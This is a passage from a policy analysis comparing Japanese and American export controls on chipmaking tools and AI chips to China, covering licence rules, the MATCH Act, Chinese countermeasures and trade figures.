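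The equipment rule also has a separate exclusion for countries with equivalent controls. If the list of 33 countries were only a reward for matching BIS's rules, BIS would not have needed both. When Japan received the exemption, it had not yet added to its control list most of the tools that BIS introduced that day.

BIS had used a more conditional approach for lithography machines. The Dutch limits on older machines were looser than the American ones, so the United States removed the allowance for American content in those machines. CISTEC says this effectively aligned the American, Japanese and Dutch limits. The lithography rule exempts countries that have their own controls on the machines, and a footnote in BIS's regulations dates Japan's control to July 2023 and the Dutch one to September 2024.

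BIS's treatment of South Korea suggests that a country's record mattered to some extent. South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has a large chip industry, but it did not receive the exemption. Under the footnote 5 rule, South Korean companies shipping one group of tools from home avoid the licence requirement only if their government has equivalent controls, a condition BIS did not set for Japan.

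Japan's earlier controls probably helped it qualify for the exemption, but the United States seems to have granted it mainly in anticipation of matching Japanese controls. Japan adopted nearly all the new entries on the tool list by May 2025, but it never adopted a rule on sales of unlisted tools to advanced factories.

### An example: an ordinary etching tool

Suppose a Japanese firm makes a tool that etches holes up to 25 times as deep as they are wide. The Japanese and American entries for deep-hole etching cover only tools that can etch holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, and no other entry for advanced equipment covers this tool. The buyer is SwaySure, a Chinese memory chipmaker with a footnote 5 mark. The tool contains several chips, but controlled American content makes up well below 25 percent of its value.

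The firm would check the sale as follows:

1. **METI's control list.** The tool is below the threshold, so it needs no licence under the list.
2. **METI's catch-all rules.** The tool's customs heading, 8486, is outside the specified goods. If there is no sign of a weapons use and METI has not sent a notice, the firm needs no licence.
3. **US jurisdiction.** The tool probably falls under 3B991, the American entry for ordinary chipmaking equipment. Because it contains chips and the buyer has a footnote 5 mark, the firm should presume that the footnote 5 rule applies.
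4. **The US exemption.** The firm is Japanese-owned and ships from Japan, so it needs no BIS licence.

The next table shows how the last answer changes with the exporter and the place of shipment. It also includes a more advanced tool under 3B993, which etches holes narrower than 40 nanometres and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. The answers cover only the footnote 5 rule, as it stood in July 2026.

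| Exporter and place of shipment | BIS licence for the ordinary tool? | BIS licence for the 3B993 tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm, from Japan | No | No, but it needs a METI licence |
| Japanese firm, from a warehouse in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Japanese-owned dealer, reselling within China | No | Yes |
| South Korean firm, from South Korea | No | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
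| Taiwanese firm, from Taiwan | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-owned firm, from Japan | Yes | Yes |

The second row applies when the Japanese company itself is the exporter. If it has a separate subsidiary headquartered in Malaysia, the rule, read literally, could require a licence for the ordinary tool too.

Losing the exemption would not necessarily stop the original sale. The firm could still ship the ordinary tool without a licence if BIS treated Japan like South Korea, but would have to apply for one if BIS treated Japan like Taiwan. BIS would consider the application case by case, because for SwaySure it presumes refusal only for more advanced tools. If the buyer were SiEn, another footnote 5 chipmaker, BIS would presume refusal even for the ordinary tool.

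An American company shipping the same tool from the United States would need a licence for either buyer.

### Policies on refusing licences

BIS publishes how it will treat license applications. For supplies to advanced factories and toolmakers in China, it presumes refusal if the user is Chinese-owned and approval if the user is headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A South Korean company's factory in China can therefore get supplies that a Chinese-owned competitor probably cannot.

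Even some Chinese buyers qualify for exceptions. BIS made Wuhan Xinxin, a chipmaker with a footnote 5 designation, eligible for a licence exception for older equipment. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm each year that the factory is not using the equipment to make advanced chips.

BIS also considers a licence application case by case if a foreign product does the same job and does not need a licence under the same US rule. A gap in Japan's controls can therefore weaken American ones. If a Japanese company can sell a comparable etching tool freely, an American competitor has a better chance of getting a licence to sell its own.

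METI has not published a presumption of approval or refusal for China, so it can refuse every application for a particular Chinese factory without announcing a policy, or approve most of them.

METI can also influence sales of unlisted tools by sending a company an inform notice or informally advising it not to proceed. Neither step has to appear in the published rules, so Japan's controls may be stricter in practice than those rules.

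There appears to be no public count of the licences METI has refused for chipmaking tools or the notices it has sent about them. BIS found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign tools in 2024, which suggests that allied controls had not stopped the trade. But BIS did not say how many of the tools were Japanese or whether they were on Japan's control list.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

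A foundry makes chips to its customers' designs and may not know what the finished product can do. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TSMC had shipped such chips to another Chinese company, according to CISTEC. BIS then ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made with 7-nanometre or finer processes from 11 November.

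BIS followed with a general rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and which exporters had to follow from 31 January, according to BIS (2025). If a foundry or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, the rule presumes that the chip is a restricted AI processor for data centres. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) lists three ways to avoid the broader licence requirement:

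- an approved or authorised chip designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold;
- the foundry packages the chip outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries and verifies the number of transistors in the final product;
- an approved packaging company verifies that number.

The last two options use transistor counts because a manufacturer can check them more easily than the customer's claims about performance. The rule also requires more reporting on newer customers, who may be more likely to divert chips.

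Japan has no such presumption and no list of approved designers. Its control covers digital chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, and a foundry would probably depend on the customer's figures to calculate a chip's TPP. METI's rules could therefore allow a Japanese foundry to accept an order that BIS would want it to investigate further.

The US rule, however, also covers foreign-made chips if making them depends on specified American technology or equipment. The exemption for Japanese toolmakers does not cover chips, so a foundry in Japan would normally have to follow the BIS rule. BIS also requires a licence to send high-bandwidth memory from Japan to China if it was made with American technology or equipment, even though this memory is not on Japan's control list.

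### The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country, with broad exceptions for Japan and 17 other close partners and quantity limits for most other countries. It would also have controlled the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most advanced closed AI models. The foundry rule amended it almost at once to limit its licence exceptions to chips from approved or authorised designers.

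In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The US therefore has no working system of this kind for Japan to copy. Japan's own AI chip control, which took effect about two weeks after the announcement, sets no quantity limits for each country and does not mention model weights.

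### Where the United States has loosened its rules

The United States has since partly relaxed its policy on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, but in July it agreed to grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200.

In January 2026 BIS amended its regulations so it could consider licence applications for some AI chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The July 2026 text on eCFR includes this change for some chips going to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. These chips still need a licence.

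The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so it is well above Japan's threshold and needs a METI licence too. The two countries' policies on chips like this are now closer than they were in 2024, mainly because the United States changed its policy. A company shipping an H200 from Japan to China still has to satisfy both governments.

BIS has not made a similar change for chipmaking. In July 2026 its default was still to refuse licence applications for most supplies to Chinese-owned advanced factories and toolmakers, and the restrictions on US citizens were still in force. Suspending the Affiliates Rule has made it easier to supply unlisted subsidiaries, but only where these other rules do not apply.

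## Why did Japan stop where it did?

Japan probably stopped mainly because American pressure eased after December 2024, when the United States exempted most Japanese tools from its new rules. Japan then matched nearly all of the American equipment list but did not restrict servicing or sales to particular factories. Such limits did not fit Japan's weapons-based rules, would have reduced its toolmakers' sales and might have provoked China. The Japanese government does not appear to have publicly explained why it left them out, so the best evidence for this explanation is the order of events.

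### What Washington asked for in 2024

The Biden administration spent years pressing Japan and the Netherlands to make it harder for Chinese companies to buy chipmaking tools, according to Negishi (2025), *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech*. In 2024, according to press reports, American officials asked Japan to restrict more kinds of tools and the servicing of machines already in China. That July, Bloomberg reported that the United States had also warned that it might apply its foreign direct product rule to products from companies such as Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, if they kept giving China access to advanced technology.

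The request for a servicing ban was important because chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Tokyo Electron and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts think China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year without this help. They may be overestimating the effect, since Chinese factories could train their own engineers and take parts from spare machines. But a servicing ban would affect tools that China has already bought, which a licence requirement for new machines cannot do.

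Japan agreed to much of the American request to control more tools, but not to the request to restrict servicing. METI had published the draft of the September 2024 controls in April, before the July threat, so they were not a response to it. The May 2025 additions, which followed the American list and exemption, are more likely to have been a concession. The sequence looks like a bargain in which Japan matched the list and the United States left control of Japanese exports to METI, though neither government has described it that way.

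### What the MATCH Act would require

Some members of Congress think the United States settled for too little. In spring 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers. "This status quo puts American companies last," said Senator Pete Ricketts, one of its sponsors, who complained that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were stronger than those of close allies (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

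FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, summarises the bill as giving the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft dated 27 March, sets out this timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

1. The administration starts talks with allied governments at once, and within 60 days gives Congress a list of the tools and factories that the bill covers.
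2. Within 90 days, it briefs Congress on which allies have not adopted the controls and what incentives might persuade them.
3. By day 150, it either certifies that every allied supplier country has adopted the controls or names those that have not.
4. If it cannot certify them all, it must extend American controls to tools and components from the countries it has named.

The administration can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies are already taking "concrete, verifiable steps". It can lift the American controls on an ally that later complies, but must restore them if that ally weakens its rules. The law would expire after five years.

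An ally's controls would have to cover both tools and factories. The draft covers all equipment that already needs an American licence for any destination in China. It presumptively includes everything under 3B001 and 3B993, the two main US headings for the tools that Japan matched in 2025. It also covers some types of tool regardless of performance.

The factories include all those in China that make advanced chips, except existing ones that foreign companies own and run. The draft also covers every site that Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned, even if the site makes only older products. It extends to companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with those firms.

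The table compares these demands with Japan's rules.

| March 2026 draft | Japan's rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refuse licences for covered tools going anywhere in China, except existing foreign-owned factories | Licence needed for listed tools, but no published policy of refusal |
| Control every deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machine | Controls only machines with an overlay accuracy of 2.4 nanometres or better |
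| Refuse licences for almost any item going to a covered factory | No such rule without a link to weapons or an inform notice |
| Refuse licences for servicing at a covered factory | No rule based on the factory |

Japan could meet the first demand without changing its published rules. "Licensing policies having the same practical effect" would count under the draft, so METI could refuse applications to export to China. METI would have to reverse its 2024 decision to release less accurate immersion machines to meet the second. The last two would require a new kind of control.

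A Japanese firm can normally sell the ordinary etching tool from the earlier example to the memory chipmaker SwaySure without a licence from either government. But the March draft would ban the sale if Japan failed to comply and SwaySure's factory was on the American list. The chips in the tool's controls would bring it under American jurisdiction, because the draft sets no minimum share of American content.

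Japan would also have difficulty meeting the deadline. METI took about 117 days to bring the 2025 tool controls from draft to entry into force, so it could add more tools within 150 days. But a rule based on what a factory makes would be a change similar to the reform of catch-all controls, which took about 18 months from the advisory panel's report. Even with the extension, Japan would have only 240 days.

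### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act had not become law as of 8 December 2026. Its supporters want to pass it as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version, and senators planned to add it to their defence bill, according to *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

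On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Negotiators had also replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that toolmakers get American permission.

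The bill's prospects looked less certain five days later, when Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected enough support for further restrictions on China. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect.

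The Netherlands has led the opposition. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the country "will not have its policies dictated to it", as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

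Neither Xinhua nor IO+ mentions a similar campaign by Japan. Japan may be lobbying privately, or it may expect the Dutch to win changes that would also help Japanese companies. Its public silence does not show that it would accept the bill's requirements.

### Chinese warnings before the 2025 controls

Japan also had reason to worry about China's reaction. Senior Chinese officials warned in 2024 of "severe economic repercussions" if Japan limited the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TMTPost's *China Warns Japan over Tighter Export Controls on Chips* (2025). Bloomberg also reported that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials it feared China would cut off critical minerals, which carmakers need.

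The fear was reasonable, because China's rare earth shipments to Japan had stalled in 2010 during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, and in August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

METI nevertheless published its draft list of new tools on 31 January 2025, and China's commerce ministry objected the same day. Its spokesperson said that a few countries, without naming Japan in this passage, had "abused export control measures to suppress China's semiconductor and other industries". The ministry urged Japan to correct its course and reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

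Relations between Japan and China were otherwise improving. Japan's foreign minister had visited Beijing in late 2024, and the two sides had agreed to promote tourism. China had also informally invited Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru to the opening of the Asian Winter Games, according to a Kyodo News report that Negishi cites. Stricter export controls could therefore have set back relations even if China took no formal action.

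METI went ahead with the controls in May. Chinese objections did not stop Japan from adding nearly the whole American tool list, but they may have helped keep servicing out of the controls. The 2024 warning covered both sales and maintenance, and Japan restricted only sales. This is consistent with Japan going as far as it thought it could without provoking serious retaliation. But American companies would have gained most if Japan had stopped servicing, so the choice is also consistent with wanting to protect Japanese business.

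### China's measures against Japan in 2026

China imposed much broader controls on Japan in 2026, but it did not present them as a response to Japan's chip controls. Relations had worsened in November 2025, after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*).

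On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users, for military purposes, or for any other use that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. It then named organisations in two rounds:

- **24 February.** China put 20 organisations on its export control list, including shipbuilding and aerospace companies, the National Defense Academy and Japan's space agency. It put another 20 on a watch list, including Subaru, the electronics maker TDK and the Institute of Science Tokyo.
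- **29 June.** China added 20 more to each list. The new entries on the control list included the National Institute for Defense Studies and three military equipment laboratories. Those on the watch list included two drone makers and several companies in the OKI electronics group.

Chinese exporters may not send dual-use goods to organisations on the control list unless the commerce ministry grants permission in special circumstances. For those on the watch list, exporters must apply for individual licences, submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods will not help Japan's military. The usual 45-day limit for deciding an application does not apply.

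China also bans people and companies in other countries from transferring Chinese dual-use goods to organisations on the control list. CISTEC's *中国当局が日本企業等を「輸出規制管理リスト」(計 20 団体)及び「注視リスト」(計 20 団体)に追加掲載（速報）* (2026) warns that this includes sales between two Japanese companies inside Japan. Japanese exporters therefore face extraterritorial rules from both the United States and China.

China's commerce ministry said in February that it aimed to stop Japan's "remilitarisation" and its alleged nuclear ambitions, according to CISTEC's *中国当局が日本企業・大学等を「輸出規制管理リスト」(計 20 団体)、及び「注視リスト」(計 20 団体)に掲載（速報）* (2026). In June its spokesperson accused Japan of "neo-militarism" and of deploying offensive weapons, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). Neither statement mentions Japan's chip controls. Satō Kei, Japan's deputy chief cabinet secretary, called the February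 measures "extremely regrettable" and demanded that China withdraw them.

The timing and the choice of organisations support China's stated reason. China acted two months after Takaichi's remark, but more than seven months after the tool controls took effect. Most of the organisations on the control list work on defence, ships, aircraft or space. Neither list includes Tokyo Electron, Canon, Nikon or Screen, Japan's best-known makers of chipmaking tools. China might have left them out because its own factories need their machines, but their absence still makes the lists look less like a response to chip controls.

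On 8 September, China took a measure closer to the chip industry. It began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical for depositing thin films on chips, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent. It said Japanese exporters were selling the chemical at unfairly low prices and harming Chinese producers. The deposits are provisional while China completes its investigation. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Kihara Minoru, protested and said Tokyo would "respond appropriately", according to Chan and Yamaguchi.

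China's 2026 measures cannot explain why Japan left servicing and factory rules out of its 2025 reforms. They may make METI more cautious now, because they show how quickly China can restrict supplies to Japanese companies. METI's October 2026 proposals contain little of importance for chipmaking, which is consistent with such caution. But the United States had introduced few new controls for Japan to match, so the proposals are weak evidence that METI has become more cautious.

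### The export control dialogue

Japan and China can also discuss these disputes through an export control dialogue between METI and China's commerce ministry. The two governments agreed to set it up in November 2023, four months after Japan began controlling the 23 tools. At the time, China objected to Japan's chip controls, while Japanese manufacturers worried about Chinese controls on minerals.

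The dialogue has not stopped either government from adding controls. METI adopted new ones in 2024 and 2025, and China adopted its own in 2026. Neither side has announced dropping a planned measure because of the talks. The dialogue may help more with individual cases, such as a delayed licence or a company that wants to leave the End User List, which China offered to discuss in September 2025.

### Law and doctrine

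Japan's export controls have a narrower purpose than American ones. When METI proposed the 2025 additions, its officials said that licences would keep the items out of weapons. According to Negishi, they argued that advanced chips could make precision-guided weapons more capable and that quantum computers could break encryption. BIS, by contrast, treats China's ability to make advanced chips as a military risk in itself. BIS can therefore justify a ban on supplying a civilian factory, whereas METI's rules restrict unlisted goods only when there is a concern about weapons.

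But the law probably allows stricter controls. Article 48 of FEFTA refers to international peace and security, which is a broader test than weapons use. The government can change the rules for unlisted goods without the Diet, and its bans on civilian exports to Russia rest on the same Act. In January 2025, the month of the draft tool controls, it sanctioned dozens of companies for allegedly helping Russia evade sanctions, including 18 Chinese firms by TMTPost's count. If Japan could ban exports to those firms, it could probably find a legal way to restrict sales to a Chinese chip factory.

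METI reformed its controls on unlisted goods in 2025, more than two years after BIS first restricted supplies to advanced Chinese factories. It could have added such a rule then, so the omission was a choice.

METI usually writes lists that apply to every country, which explains some of the smaller gaps, such as the missing entries for conventional ion implanters and certain optical measuring tools. Japan has no equivalent of the lighter American category, so METI could list these tools only by requiring licences for sales to chipmakers in Taiwan and the United States as well as China.

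METI also prefers to act with international agreement. The shared controls on gate-all-around technology and quantum computers met its advisory panel's conditions for acting without Wassenaar, which include support from many countries. The American rules on factories and servicing do not meet those conditions, and the European reaction to the MATCH Act shows that the rules are far from generally accepted.

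### Commercial interest

Japan's toolmakers earn a large share of their revenue in China, where their sales reached a record in 2024. A rule on factories would affect much more of this business than the control list does, because it would cover ordinary tools, spare parts and materials. A limit on servicing would also reduce income from machines the companies have already sold, and might persuade customers to choose Chinese tools next time.

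American critics suspect that allied governments are protecting such sales. Representative Rich McCormick wants allies to stand "shoulder-to-shoulder with us", according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner. METI has also talked about fair competition.

Protecting sales cannot have been Japan's only aim, because it required licences for tools going to makers of older chips, exports that the United States often treats more leniently. Japan may have omitted an entry for ion implanters to help industry, since subsidiaries of Sumitomo Heavy Industries and Nissin Electric make them, but METI's lack of a lighter control category explains the omission equally well.

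Licensing also costs companies less than a ban. METI can add a tool to the control list, satisfy Washington that Japan controls it, and still approve sales to civilian customers. A published policy of refusing licenses would remove that discretion. Without figures on METI's decisions, it is impossible to tell how often the ministry has used that discretion to protect trade.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

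The table sets Japan's decisions beside the main outside events.

| Date | Pressure from abroad | Japan's decision |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2024 | The United States asks for more controls and threatens to apply its own rules; China warns of retaliation | METI adopts controls that it had developed with other governments |
| December 2024 | The United States adds 21 kinds of equipment and exempts most Japanese exports | None announced |
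| January to May 2025 | China objects to the draft | METI adopts 19 of the 21 |
| April to October 2025 | The United States drops its AI Diffusion Rule and begins to relax chip sales to China | METI reforms the rules for unlisted goods without a factory rule |
| January to September 2026 | China restricts exports to Japan; Congress considers the MATCH Act | METI tightens its AI chip entry and adds equipment with programmable chips, both of which the Cabinet or METI had prepared in 2025 |

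American pressure is the explanation that best fits this record. Japan made its largest additions soon after the United States had threatened its toolmakers and then exempted them, and it made no comparable additions after the United States turned its attention to trade talks with China. Two measures fit this explanation less well, though neither had much effect on the supply of tools to Chinese factories. Japan proposed the September 2024 controls before the United States issued its own, and its rule on programmable chips has no apparent American model.

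Fear of China explains Japan's restraint less well, because Japan went furthest in the months after China's warnings. Commercial interest and legal doctrine changed little over these years, so they cannot explain the burst of new controls in early 2025, but they help explain the limits of those controls. Adding tools to the list required only familiar procedures and left METI free to approve sales, while a rule on factories or servicing would have required a new legal approach and put more trade at risk.

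The dates do not show whether Japan refused to restrict servicing or whether the United States stopped asking once it had the longer list of tools.

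## What happened to Japanese equipment sales to China?

Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 42 percent in 2024, the first full year under the new controls, to 2.18 trillion yen. They fell by 12 percent in 2025 and by another 15 percent, year on year, in the first half of 2026. The available figures show no clear break when any of the Japanese controls began. They are also not enough to tell whether the controls work, because they combine restricted tools with tools that need no licence.

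### The customs figures

Japan's Ministry of Finance records the value and weight of these exports by country. The figures below come from the 2024 and 2025 tables of *Exports by Principal Commodity by Area (Country)* and from *Value of Exports and Imports* (2026). Figures for 2023 and for each half of 2025 are approximate because they are calculated from the ministry's percentage changes.

| Period | Exports to China (billion yen) | Weight (tonnes) | Value per tonne (million yen) | New Japanese controls on tools |
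|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1,531 | about 61,700 | 24.8 | 23 July |
| 2024 | 2,177 | 72,076 | 30.2 | 8 September |
| January to June 2025 | about 926 | about 33,600 | 27.6 | 28 May |
| July to December 2025 | about 984 | about 35,200 | 28.0 | None |
| January to June 2026 | 785 | 30,874 | 25.4 | None |

For comparison, Japan exported 4,067 billion yen of such equipment to all countries in 2022, according to the Japan Foreign Trade Council.

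China's share of Japan's chip-making equipment exports has fallen since early 2024. It was above 50 percent for three straight quarters through March 2024, according to TechNode's *Half of Japan's chip-making equipment exports headed to China in Q1* (2024), which cites Nikkei Asia. It was about 41 percent in the first half of 2025 and 33 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the ministry's figures.

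More recent figures do not separate equipment sales to China. In October 2026, Japan's equipment exports to all countries were 49.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Japan's October Exports Rise 20.5% as U.S. Shipments Climb 23.9%* (2026). Sales to China may account for some of that increase.

### Is there a break when the controls began?

The July 2023 controls did not reduce total sales to China. China took more than half of Japan's equipment exports in each of the three quarters starting in July 2023, the month the controls took effect. In the first quarter of 2024, exports to China were worth $3.32 billion, 82 percent more than a year earlier.

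Japanese equipment sales to China fell after the September 2024 controls, and in the first half of 2025 they were about 15 percent below the 2024 half-year average. But METI added few chipmaking tools to its controls that September, so the additions are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

The May 2025 controls covered many more tools, but they came after most of this decline. They were in force for only the last five weeks of the first half of 2025, and exports then rose by about 6 percent in the second half. Exports fell sharply again in the first half of 2026, by about 20 percent. The May controls may have contributed to that fall, because toolmakers can take months to fill an order. Half-yearly figures could also hide a rush of deliveries before a control began and a short dip afterwards.

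The value per tonne of Japan's equipment exports to China fell by 8 percent in 2025, while the figure for South Korea rose by 24 percent. This is weak evidence that Chinese buyers are getting fewer advanced tools, which probably cost more for their weight. However, the figure for China had risen by 22 percent in 2024, after the first controls. The category also includes parts and machines for making flat-panel displays, so a change in the mix of goods could also have caused the fall.

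### Why sales rose and then fell

#### Stockpiling and older chips

Chinese companies had good reason to buy early, because the United States was pressing Japan for more controls in 2024 and buyers could expect some tools to become harder to get. Buying ahead of controls raises sales at first and lowers them later, which fits the pattern from 2023 to 2026. The leaders of a US House committee wrote in letters to toolmakers that China was stockpiling equipment, and cited reports that it was buying more than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan combined.

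China was also building factories for older chips, which Japan's controls largely do not affect. According to the committee's report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, China's capacity to make advanced logic chips has grown little since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips has risen. Much of the extra equipment therefore probably went to factories making older chips. Some may also have gone to advanced factories, since many unlisted tools are useful for both.

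#### Demand in other countries

Japan's equipment exports to other markets grew as those to China fell. In 2025, exports to South Korea rose by 11.7 percent and those to Southeast Asia by 23.1 percent, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance. Exports to the rest of Asia, probably mostly to Taiwan, rose by about half. In the first half of 2026, exports to the United States rose by 22.3 percent and those to the EU by 65.4 percent.

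Demand for memory and AI chips is a likely reason for the growth in sales to South Korea and Taiwan, whose chipmakers supply much of the hardware for AI data centres. This growth explains why China's share of sales fell, but it could explain the drop in the amount China bought only if toolmakers were short of capacity and served other customers first.

Japan's total exports to China rose by 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Japan's imports from China set to hit record high in 2026* (2026), so a general decline in trade does not explain the fall either. Japan's exports of integrated circuits to China rose by 80.5 percent in the first half of the year.

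#### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Their share of the world market rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. They made most of these gains outside lithography. The committee wrote in October 2025 that China had not yet produced a commercially viable deep-ultraviolet lithography machine.

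An investment body of the Shenzhen city government owns SiCarrier, a toolmaker that competes with the Japanese firms, and two of those firms' customers, the chipmakers SwaySure and PST. The chipmakers can buy Japanese tools now and replace them with SiCarrier's as those improve.

Sources disagree about whether the controls have sped up this replacement. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said Japan's restrictions had forced Chinese firms to innovate faster and were backfiring on Japanese industry. The committee argued that tighter controls would make little difference to China's efforts, since Beijing already gives domestic toolmaking a high priority. China's three main state chip funds have raised about $100 billion since 2014. Most of the Chinese firms' gains from 2020 to 2023 came before Japan's controls, so the controls cannot have started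 the trend, but they may have strengthened it.

### Sales that the customs figures miss

Customs figures count goods by shipping route, while toolmakers report sales by customer, so the two can differ widely. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34 percent to about $2 billion, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, which draws on Nikkei Asia. Yet the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. Part of that was for services, but American companies also supply China from factories in Malaysia and Singapore.

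Japanese companies could do the same, so Japan's export figures may understate their sales. Index.vn also reports that China's imports of equipment from Japan continued to grow, although Japan recorded a fall in 2025. The figures may differ because importing countries usually record where goods were made, even if the goods arrive through a third country.

Figures for finished chips also differ between sources. Caixin's *Japan's Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026) reports that Japan's exports of integrated circuits to China rose by nearly 48 percent in 2025, while Japanese customs recorded a fall of 2.9 percent. Both sources show that equipment exports declined.

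### How much Tokyo Electron depends on China

China provided as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, according to Caixin's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), citing the House committee's report. The share was 36 percent for both ASML and Applied Materials. Tokyo Electron therefore had more to lose from a broad ban than either company, which helps explain the commercial interest in keeping Japan's controls narrow.

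Tokyo Electron makes tools for coating and developing wafers, etching, deposition and cleaning. Japan's control list covers advanced versions of all these tools, but the company also sells less advanced ones, and its total revenue from China does not show how much comes from advanced tools and how much from less advanced ones.

### The Select Committee's report

The House Select Committee published its report on 7 October 2025 after an 11-month investigation. It collected sales data from five companies: Tokyo Electron, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Together they have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market. The data covered each company's fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee's totals leave out other Japanese firms, such as Screen (cleaning tools), Lasertec (mask inspection tools) and Advantest (chip testers).

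The committee found that:

- Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.
- China's share of the companies' revenue rose from about 25 to 39 percent over the same period.
- State-owned enterprises provided 69 percent of their Chinese revenue in 2024.
- Eight Chinese companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and five of the eight were "restricted entities".
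- For four of the five toolmakers combined, restricted entities provided 45 percent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024.

A "restricted entity" here is a company on the Entity List, a US investment blacklist or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or a known affiliate of such a company. Sales to restricted entities were not necessarily illegal and may not have required a licence. The committee did not investigate whether any company broke the law, and it assumed the data the companies supplied were accurate.

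The committee's 45 percent figure counts companies that were restricted at the time of the report, including some that were not yet restricted when they bought the tools. Washington added SwaySure, SiEn and PST to the Entity List only in December 2024, for example. The figure is a fair measure of how much these companies relied on foreign tools, but it overstates how much toolmakers sold to customers that were already restricted.

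#### What it found about Japanese sales

The committee concluded that Tokyo Electron and ASML had substantially increased their revenue from restricted entities as the United States tightened its rules on American companies. Their sales to these buyers fell slightly in early 2025. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025), the committee attributed the increase to inconsistent rules, which let foreign suppliers sell to some Chinese firms that American companies could not supply.

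This is good evidence that Japanese and Dutch controls allowed more sales to companies the United States was trying to restrict. It does not show that Tokyo Electron simply took over orders American companies had lost, because China was buying more equipment from all the toolmakers. It also does not show that METI's controls failed in Japan's own aim of keeping technology out of weapons.

The committee also wrote that Japan and the Netherlands had restricted exports of certain Tokyo Electron and ASML tools to particular users, in addition to their countrywide controls on China. METI's published rules for chipmaking tools contain no such restriction. The committee may have meant licence decisions, inform notices or informal advice to companies.

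It recommended that Washington use "incentives and leverage" to bring Japan and the Netherlands fully into line. It called for a China-wide ban or licence requirement on tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers, and for American rules to apply to allied tools if the allies did not agree.

#### The industry's position

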